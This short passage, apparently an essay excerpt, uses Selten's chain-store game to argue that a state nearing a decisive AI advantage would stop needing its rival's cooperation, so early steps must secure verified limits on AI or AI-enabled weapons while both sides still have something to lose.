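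A state about to gain a decisive advantage would have little further need for its rival's cooperation, just as the chain store in Selten's game has nobody left to deter in the last town. The state would probably know this before its rival did. The early steps would therefore have to lead to verified limits on AI, or on the weapons it makes possible, while both sides still had something to lose.
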